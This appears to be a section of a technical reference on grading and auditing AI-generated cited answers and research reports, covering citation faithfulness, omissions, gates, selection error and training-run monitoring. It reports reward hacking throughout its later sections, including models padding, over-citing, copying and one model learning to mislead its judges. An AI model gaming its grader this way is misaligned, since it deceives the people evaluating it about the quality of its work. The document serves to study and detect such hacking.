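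A grader can reduce the problem by rating sources. Looking up a site in a database takes little effort, and NPR used several databases to identify state-controlled and state-aligned media, but covering enough sites is harder. The four search engines that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested cited 7,675 sites, 59% of them only once. The 25 most cited sites received 24% of the citations but supplied only 3% of the machine-written pages. A grader that accepted only those 25 would exclude nearly all the machine-written pages, but also about three-quarters of the citations. Menick and colleagues add that even Wikipedia contains errors and that no list of trusted sites could cover every claim.

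It is probably better to treat an unrated site as unknown than as bad, and to require a second source for important claims. The second source has to be independent, because a network of propaganda sites can publish the same story many times.

A rating would not have helped with the Red Bull answer, since the page reported the slogan accurately. To catch that error, the grader needs a separate truth check that lets the judge use outside knowledge. The judge shouldn't use outside knowledge when checking support, so the two checks need separate prompts.

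### Citations added afterwards

A model may also produce an answer first and then find a passage to cite for it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and their experiment is the source of the widely quoted figure that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered each question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and ran the model again. The original passage still supported the answer, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored the added phrase.

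| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage it had not cited | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |

The 57% is therefore the highest of three results, and it measures how often a deliberate trap misled the model, not how often the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The percentages cover only the cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, and they come from one model and one set of questions. The team also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing added.

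Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison in their tests of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It mattered most for passages the model already cited for something else. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages with the phrase added. It cited all of them without the phrase, because they had chosen passages that it already cited. Nothing about post-rationalization can therefore be inferred from a high rate in this set-up.

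For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the rate was zero without the phrase. Adding the phrase raised it to 14% on questions from the collection Wallat and colleagues used, but to only 3% on questions about ordinary web text. The two studies used different models and counting rules, so the gap between 14% and 57% is hard to explain.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available.

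In some of these cases, the model might just be following instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the altered passage does contain the added words. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, although the study could reliably detect only changes of at least about seven percentage points.

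*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside a model. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation. That likelihood depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, at least in a small model with very simple documents.

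It is debatable whether a grader should check that a model used the document it cites. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, hold that citations exist so that readers can verify an answer, and they want models to cite relevant documents even for facts the models could state without them. A historian who knows a date by heart may still cite a reference book, and the citation is just as useful to the reader. Penalising such citations would discourage models from providing evidence.

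Whether a model relied on the source it cites arguably matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where many readers can't judge the sources themselves. Van Dort and Heuss argue that an unfaithful citation in these fields can make misinformation look credible. A model that recalls a drug dose from training and cites a guideline that happens to agree may also keep giving the old dose after the guideline changes.

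Checking support seems to be enough for grading a finished text, because a supported claim is equally useful however the model arrived at it. When training or approving a system, whether the model relied on its sources matters more, because it helps predict answers the grader hasn't seen. Source ratings, whole-answer judging and coverage rubrics can't measure this reliance, because it may leave no trace in the text.

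A builder can test reliance by removing the cited passage and running the model again. But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because another passage may contain the same fact. Altering the passage is more informative. Suppose the altered passage names Bonn as the capital of Germany. If the model still answers Berlin and cites that passage, an ordinary support check will now reject the citation. A model that answers Bonn passes the test, but a planted page could fool it the same way. It is therefore safer to alter facts the model has no good reason to dispute, such as details of an invented company.

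Each test requires at least one more run of the model and control over the passages it reads. This takes little compute with small models, and Khan and Bhuyan scored more than 36,000 cases on free hardware. They suggest using their test as a penalty during training, but haven't tried it. They always put the added words at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might learn only to ignore the ends of passages.

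For research agents, a log of what each part of the system read allows a partial check without another run. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, annotators compare a report with the plan and the one-page research notes available to the agent that wrote it. If a fact is in neither the plan nor the notes, the agent probably took it from memory or made it up. If it is in the notes, the agent may still have known it beforehand.

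### Supported claims that mislead together

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley written by a Llama model. The biography combined the birth year of a swimmer by that name, 1936, with the death year of another Dick Hanley, 1970, who was involved in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim for one man or the other, so the biography scored 100% on FActScore, which checks claims separately.

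The proposed remedy groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks all the claims against that page alone. The score for a biography that combined three men called John Hemming dropped from 100% to 71%. When people applied the method to biographies by two open-weight models, the scores were 8% to 16% lower than with FActScore. The models are old, and the test used only names that several people share, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary requests. Grouping the claims and searching for the right page add a modest amount of work, but the method corrects only mistaken identity.

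Selective evidence is harder to detect. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement improves memory. Of eight trials, three found a benefit and five did not. An answer that accurately reports only the three positive trials passes every support check. If all eight trials appeared in good journals, source ratings won't reveal the problem either.

Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim, as in a debate, though they had not tested the idea. In this case, the second model could find the five negative trials. The grader would need at least one more search and one more verdict for each disputed claim. The second model might make a settled question look open by finding one bad source, so its evidence needs checking too.

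A judge that reads the whole answer can also detect misleading emphasis. One of NPR's questions was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. A support check would count that caveat as another acceptable claim wherever it appeared.

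NPR's reviewers checked whether each answer began accurately, correctly analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They counted an answer as a success only if it met all three conditions. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Because the rule counts both mixed answers and completely wrong ones as failures, a builder should report the two separately.

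Grading answers on bias and choice of sources as well as factual accuracy can change the result a great deal. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study of four chatbots. About 36% of their answers on elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. More than half therefore failed without a recorded factual error. People can disagree about what counts as bias, so the 90% is less certain than the 36%.

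Expert judging also costs much more than a support check. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 expert-judged responses. That is large for an evaluation, but a tiny fraction of the answers in a typical training run. An LLM judge could grade far more, but it might again favour long or heavily formatted answers.

### What the answer leaves out

An answer about a medicine would get a perfect support score if it gave the correct dose and cited the right guideline, even if it omitted the guideline's warning that people with kidney disease need a lower dose.

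A model rewarded for supporting its claims may leave out true claims that no short quotation can support, as well as doubtful ones. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require evidence about the occupation of every president. A general statistic about a large set of documents has the same problem.

Benchmarks for research agents often measure completeness separately from support. According to Rao and colleagues, DRBench, for example, uses one procedure to grade a report's quality and another to check whether the cited pages support its claims.

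The most direct way to measure completeness is with a coverage rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. For the medicine, the list might include the usual dose, the kidney warning and any dangerous interactions. A judge marks which points appear, and the score is the share found. This score would have shown the problem in the GRPO run on ASQA, where the support reward rose while the answers lost much of the expected content.

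The main drawback of a rubric is that someone who knows the subject has to write one for each question, and may forget something important. A rubric can also be gamed. In the medical training run described at the start, answers became more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Source ratings and tests that alter a passage don't help with omissions, because they examine only the sources the model already has. Judging the whole answer can help if the judge knows what is missing.

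Citations can also be missing. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a reader asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The citations are attached to the word "novel" and to the title, but not to the answer, three months. A score that averages over citations would not show this, but a rubric could require a source for the answer.

Some answers need more than one source to support them. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004. The answer needs both citations, but a judge with background knowledge of the capital may accept the second alone.

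One study measured how much of the necessary evidence models cited, using questions for which the full set of necessary documents was known. GPT-5.2 cited essentially all of it when one document was enough. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four documents, it cited 87%, even counting only the questions it answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. Ordinary questions don't come with a list of necessary documents, so a builder would have to create one for a test set.

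The grader can partly remedy this without a list. It already has the cited source, so it can ask a judge whether the source contains a condition or warning that would change how a reader understands the claim. This adds one verdict per claim. It could catch the omission of the guideline's kidney warning, but not of a warning that appears only in a document the model never cited.

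## Combining the checks and auditing the grader

A bad text can pass any one of the checks described so far, so a builder normally combines several and tests the combination. Each check can be a gate, which rejects a text or gives it a score of zero; a scored check, which contributes part of the total; or a watched measure, which goes into a log for people to read but doesn't affect the grade.

### Gates and scored checks

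Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used one gate and four scored checks to grade a research agent. A second model repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompts to raise

reward = G × (weighted average of the four scored checks)

G is 1 if the report answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the average results on 200 questions about topics that the optimizer had never seen.

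| Check | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (the gate) | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Cited page exists | 82.7% | 91.3% |
| Cited page is relevant | 80.4% | 89.8% |
| Cited page supports the claim | 52.7% | 62.2% |
| Citations numbered correctly | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The gate multiplies the rest of the score, so a wrong answer with perfect citations scores zero. If correctness were just another item in the sum, that answer would keep all its citation credit, much as DR Tulu's reward gave 0.4 for real snippets that supported nothing. Nearly every report passed the numbering check from the start, so the check raised all the scores by about the same amount and had almost no effect on the optimizer. It would be more useful as a gate, where it could still catch an occasional malformed report.

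Gates suit checks that rarely fail a good text, because one mistake reduces the score to zero. A report that deserves 0.9 loses all of it if a gate wrongly rejects it, but at most 0.25 if one of four equally weighted checks is wrong. Tests with a definite answer, such as whether every citation label matches a document the model retrieved, therefore make good gates. Support verdicts are wrong too often to be gates, so they belong in the score. A reference lookup can act as a gate when a DOI leads to a different work, but probably not when the index has no record. Lumer and colleagues could use correctness as a gate because their questions had known answers, which most essay questions don't.

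A gate can also be too strict for the model in training. If all the answers to a question fail, they all score zero and GRPO has no score differences to learn from.

When a system can revise its work, a gate can return the text instead of scoring it. *MIRA* (2026) describes an agent that writes illustrated reports and a gate that checks each draft's length, links to local files and evidence, among other things. For each failure, the agent gets the value found, the value required and an instruction for fixing it. Once a draft passes, the gate records a digital fingerprint of that version, so the agent can't change the text afterwards. A pass means only that the report is fit to deliver, since the gate doesn't test whether its claims are true.

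An example from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges that compare research reports, suggests why such rules should be separate from the judge. One report had no references but contained precise-looking details, such as a "60.82% power reduction". The Gemini judge flagged the citations as possibly fictional but still gave the report credit for being specific. A gate that required real references would have rejected the report before it reached the judge.

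However the checks are combined, the builder should keep the separate results. In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues gave the prompt-writing model only the total score instead of comments on each check, and a gain of 0.075 on unseen topics became a loss of 0.021. Each figure averages only two runs, and GRPO can't use comments anyway. But a person trying to fix a grader, much like the prompt-writing model, can learn little from a total about what to change.

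### Measures to watch without rewarding

It is usually better to monitor length, copied share and citation count than to reward them, because none of them has a value that is right for every answer. Six citations may be too many for one answer and too few for another, so a reward based on the count would often be wrong even if nobody tried to exploit it.

Penalties are also risky because they tend to replace one shortcut with another. When Pham and colleagues penalised copied words, their model produced vacuous sentences and refusals instead. Across their models and question sets, training with either a copy penalty or a KL penalty led to some shortcut in about nine cases out of ten. The support reward was given for anything the checker couldn't reject, so blocking one shortcut left the others available.

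A measure outside the reward also remains useful as evidence. A rise in citation count may show only that training is working as designed if the count is part of the score, whereas a rise in an unscored count suggests that something else in the grader is rewarding citations, and someone should find out what.

The builder needs to decide in advance what counts as a worrying change. Pham and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one and recorded a shortcut if the copied share, vacuous share or refusal rate rose by more than a set margin, or if answers became shorter than a set fraction of their original length. It helps to watch all four measures together.

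There are exceptions. A product may have a real word limit, which can be a gate. Authored-Sentence Credit can penalize copying because it penalizes vacuous and unsupported sentences just as heavily. Watching the measures is also a weaker protection than it seems if the builder keeps rerunning training until they look normal, because this selects on the measures and gradually turns them into targets.

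### Four answers and three scores

Selection error is a simple way to compare possible scores. For each pair of texts that differ in true quality, a grader gets 1 if it scores the worse text higher, 0.5 if it ties them and 0 if it scores the better text higher. The selection error is the average over all such pairs. A perfect grader averages 0, and choosing by coin flip averages 0.5.

Suppose four answers to the same question each have one citation per sentence. Answer A has six authored sentences, five of them supported. B has six sentences copied from the sources. C is A with six vacuous sentences added, and D has eight authored sentences, none of them supported. Suppose also that the true order, from best to worst, is A, C, B, D. C has the same useful content as A but makes it harder to find, B is accurate but only repeats its sources, and D is entirely unsupported.

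| Answer | Citations | Share supported | Share authored, not vacuous and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| B | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0/6 = 0 |
| C | 12 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| D | 8 | 0/8 = 0 | 0/8 = 0 |

The four answers make six pairs. In the next table, the better answer of each pair comes first.

| Pair | Citation count | Share supported | Share authored, not vacuous and supported |
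|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Selection error | 3.5/6 = 0.58 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.5/6 = 0.08 |

Citation count does worse than a coin flip, and the share supported does no better than one. The share supported ranks every pair that includes D correctly and every other pair incorrectly. It ranks the unsupported answer last, but it also ranks copying and padding above honest writing. A builder who had tested it only on A and D would have measured a selection error of zero. The test texts therefore have to include the kinds of answer an optimizer would produce.

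The strictest score fails to separate B from D, because it gives both zero. Weighting the strict share at 0.9 and the share supported at 0.1 would fix this, giving the answers scores of 0.83, 0.47, 0.10 and 0, in the right order. However, it would also give a small reward for copying, which might be easier for a weak model to earn than the rest of the score.

The result also depends on the true order, which the example assumes, so a builder has to decide what a good answer is before measuring the checks. If readers wanted quotations and ranked the answers B, A, C, D, the share supported would have a selection error of only 0.17 and the strict share 0.42.

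### A task with an exact true score

Nobody can calculate the true quality of an essay, so it is hard to know how far a grader departs from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a much narrower task. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email, and a small language model explains the decision in two to four sentences. The decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and level of authentication. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

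A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break that guarantee. An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Its recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that it cites. The true score is the F1 of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so its precision was 3/8, its recall was 1, and its score was 0.55.

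Arunkumar and colleagues then made several worse graders by damaging one part of the exact one, and audited them before training. For each of 60 cases, they used six test explanations:

- a faithful one
- one with half the reason
- one that cited every feature
- one that stated only the decision
- one with the wrong decision
- one that cited only irrelevant features

Because they knew every true score, they could calculate each grader's selection error and how much it overrated or underrated explanations on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each grader. They also computed the exact score during training, without letting it influence the training.

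The audit figures in the table come from a second version of the audit, which used cases from the training tasks and could include the LLM judge. The team ran it after these training runs, but the lenient grader's selection error was still 0.21. The model's true score before training was 0.73. Where there are two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | Average over- or underrating | True score after training |
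|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Lenient: are the cited features sufficient? | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall without precision | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Only the decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| One access rule missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| LLM judge | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

The lenient grader produced the clearest reward hacking. In the first run, its own score reached 0.94 on new cases while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to cite too many features. An explanation that cites every feature always gives sufficient reasons, so unnecessary citations did not lower the grader's score. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so monitoring length alone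 would not have revealed the problem.

The grader that checked only the decision failed differently, because almost every explanation already stated the right decision. Whole groups therefore received identical scores, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A gate used as the whole reward has this weakness once the model can pass it reliably.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a grader that overrates texts does more damage than one that underrates them. The table only partly supports this, because the lenient grader and the one with 15% random errors had similar selection errors and did similar damage. The difference appears when they adjust for how many training steps taught the model anything. A more practical reason to prefer a strict grader is that its mistakes are easier to notice. The randomly wrong grader gave scores below the true ones, which would have made someone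 suspicious, while the lenient one gave near-perfect scores.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm. The model trained with it finished at 0.87, the same as the average for the exact score, and the audit had predicted this from the judge's low selection error. But the judge's job was easy, because it only listed the features that an explanation mentioned, and a program calculated the rest of the score. This was also a single run, so it is weak evidence about judges that have to rate the quality of an essay.

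The team repeated the lenient-grader experiment ten times with different software and settings. The measured damage was above zero in all ten runs and statistically clear in seven, but it ranged only from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Selection error therefore seems to predict which graders will cause damage better than it predicts how much. These experiments all used small models explaining access rules, and nobody has shown that the same figures would predict damage to essays.

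Even an exact average can hide over-citing. In a further test, on rules adapted from real software, the over-citing model had the highest combined score of any model tested, 0.78, with recall of 0.97 and precision of only 0.70. Citing almost everything was a good strategy there, so the over-citing was visible only in the separate figures.

### Weak and strong graders

The medical training described at the start of this reference had no exact score, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The gap between the graders was wider in science, where the weak one agreed with the panel on 76% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

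Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader, start → end | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the newly won credit was false by the panel's standard. The true share could be higher, because a criterion counted as rejected only if the panel was unanimous. But an unreliable grader also changes some verdicts at random, and those changes can look like new credit, so the rise in the false share is better evidence of gaming than its starting level. With the strong grader, the share showed no upward trend.

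Results on a separate health benchmark were similar. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its training score was still rising. The model trained with the strong grader improved until the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted more than 53,000 cases of false credit. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A builder can therefore write test answers for these three faults before choosing a grader.

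Even with the strong grader, medical answers became more complete but less correct and much less concise. Their overall quality fell by about 1.0 point, compared with about 2.3 points with the weak grader. The rest of the problem was probably in the criteria, since about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should include. A better grader can apply the existing criteria more accurately, but someone still has to write the missing ones.

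### Auditing before training

The builder of a grader can start an audit with a few dozen good answers from the system to be graded, then make copies of each with edits whose effect on quality is obvious. This avoids ranking hundreds of unrelated answers by hand.

| Change to a good answer | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Reverse one supported fact | Fall |
| Replace a real reference with an invented one | Fall |
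| Add a real but irrelevant source to every sentence | Fall |
| Replace the model's sentences with copied ones | Fall, unless readers want quotations |
| Add six vacuous sentences | Fall |
| Remove an important warning | Fall |
| Delete an unsupported sentence | Rise |
| Change the layout but not the words | Stay the same |

The builder should calculate selection error separately for each change. Suppose a grader always judges six of the first seven changes correctly and always gets the other one wrong. Its average error is only 0.14, but an optimizer can still exploit the change it misjudges. For the last row, neither version is better, so the builder measures how far the score moves.

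If the grader overrates a kind of bad text, training can teach the model to write it, and if the grader underrates a kind of good text, such as an honest refusal, training can make the model stop writing it. Recording these two kinds of error separately helps the builder decide what to repair first. A fault that a model can produce easily, such as padding, is usually more urgent than one that is harder to produce.

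Planted errors tend to be easier to detect than real ones, so testing the grader on edited answers is not enough. The builder can also sample sixteen answers to each question, select the one the grader ranks highest, and compare the selected answers with randomly chosen ones. This can reveal the grader's weaknesses before any training.

Comparing them fairly requires held-out judges that weren't used to choose or train anything. At least one should come from a different company, and at least one should rate overall quality without seeing the criteria. In the medical training, judges with and without the criteria reached opposite verdicts.

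The builder should also hold out some questions, preferably on separate topics. Lumer and colleagues tested seven versions of their prompts on 24 questions and picked the best, which appeared to gain 0.202. On 500 questions about new topics, it gained 0.079. The gap probably arose because the team had picked the luckiest version on a small sample. The winning prompts contained a long list of answers to the training questions, but the list probably doesn't explain the gap, because it added almost nothing to the score even on the exact questions it covered.

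An audit of a grader has to continue once training starts, because a good result on fixed texts can mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a larger one. Some reasoned through an answer before scoring it, and others scored it immediately. On fixed texts, with 100 as perfect agreement with the larger judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 88 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 86. Yet models trained with the reasoning judge received far higher scores from the larger judge, while models trained with the other showed severe reward hacking.

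### Tracking a training run

The training score can't reveal its own mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing a case where every answer the grader accepts is correct with one where some of them are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training produces the same records, however detailed they are. No program can distinguish the two cases using only those records.

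In their experiment, a small model had to replace a string of digits according to certain rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then checked a random quarter of the accepted answers properly and corrected the training to make the errors less likely. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by checking every accepted answer. The task was artificial and the audit made no mistakes, but the result suggests that a partial audit can give much of the benefit of a full one.

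The proof rules out a guarantee, but a monitor may still work if gaming leaves a recognisable trace. Mahmoud and colleagues found a monitor that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers would be without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training score showed no sign of the peak.

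*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies other warning signs in a test environment called CHERRL, which adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score when an answer has a known feature, such as particular words. The paper counts hacking as having begun once the gap between the scores with and without the bonus has grown and the feature has become common among the top-scoring answers. This happened in six of eight set-ups, between steps 68 and 478. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, so they are worth watching first.

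An AI agent searched the training logs without seeing the bonus and estimated the starting points to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each missed three of the six cases. Gradual changes are much easier to see by comparing early answers with late ones. A real builder doesn't know the hidden bonus, but can track the gap between the training grader and a held-out judge.

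If held-out judging is expensive, it matters which answers receive it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with programming tasks in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. GRPO reinforces a passing answer more strongly when most of its group fails. In a group of 16, a lone passing answer gets an advantage (its weight in the training update) of 3.75, while each of eight passing answers gets 0.97. The researchers therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first.

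They also changed the penalty for a cheat that the audit caught. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If the only passes in a group are cheats and all of them are reduced to 0, every score is equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Giving the cheats −1 instead makes them less likely. With this penalty and an audit of up to a third of the passes, cheating fell almost to zero in all three runs. Checking groups in random order took about twice as many checks, and 36% to 52% of answers were cheats late in training. Citation scores are rarely a simple pass or fail, so the method would need adapting, but the same reasoning suggests starting the audit with an answer that scores far above the rest of its group.

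### Reading the highest-scoring answers

Held-out judges can share a weakness with the judge used in training. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, models trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the larger judge. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was also tested on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger systems. The researchers read its answers and found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing the tasks. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected showed this pattern, so reading a handful would have exposed it.

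People should therefore regularly read a random sample of the highest-scoring answers, because answers that use a successful shortcut will be among them. If 10% of these answers use a shortcut, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that does. Readers are more likely to recognise the shortcut if they also see the model's answers to the same questions from before training. They should first read without the scores or the judge's comments, which could persuade readers as easily as they persuade another judge.

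Once readers find a shortcut, the builder can add examples of it to the test texts, change the grader and run the audit again. The new grader needs the full set of tests, because fixing one shortcut may make another more effective at raising scores.
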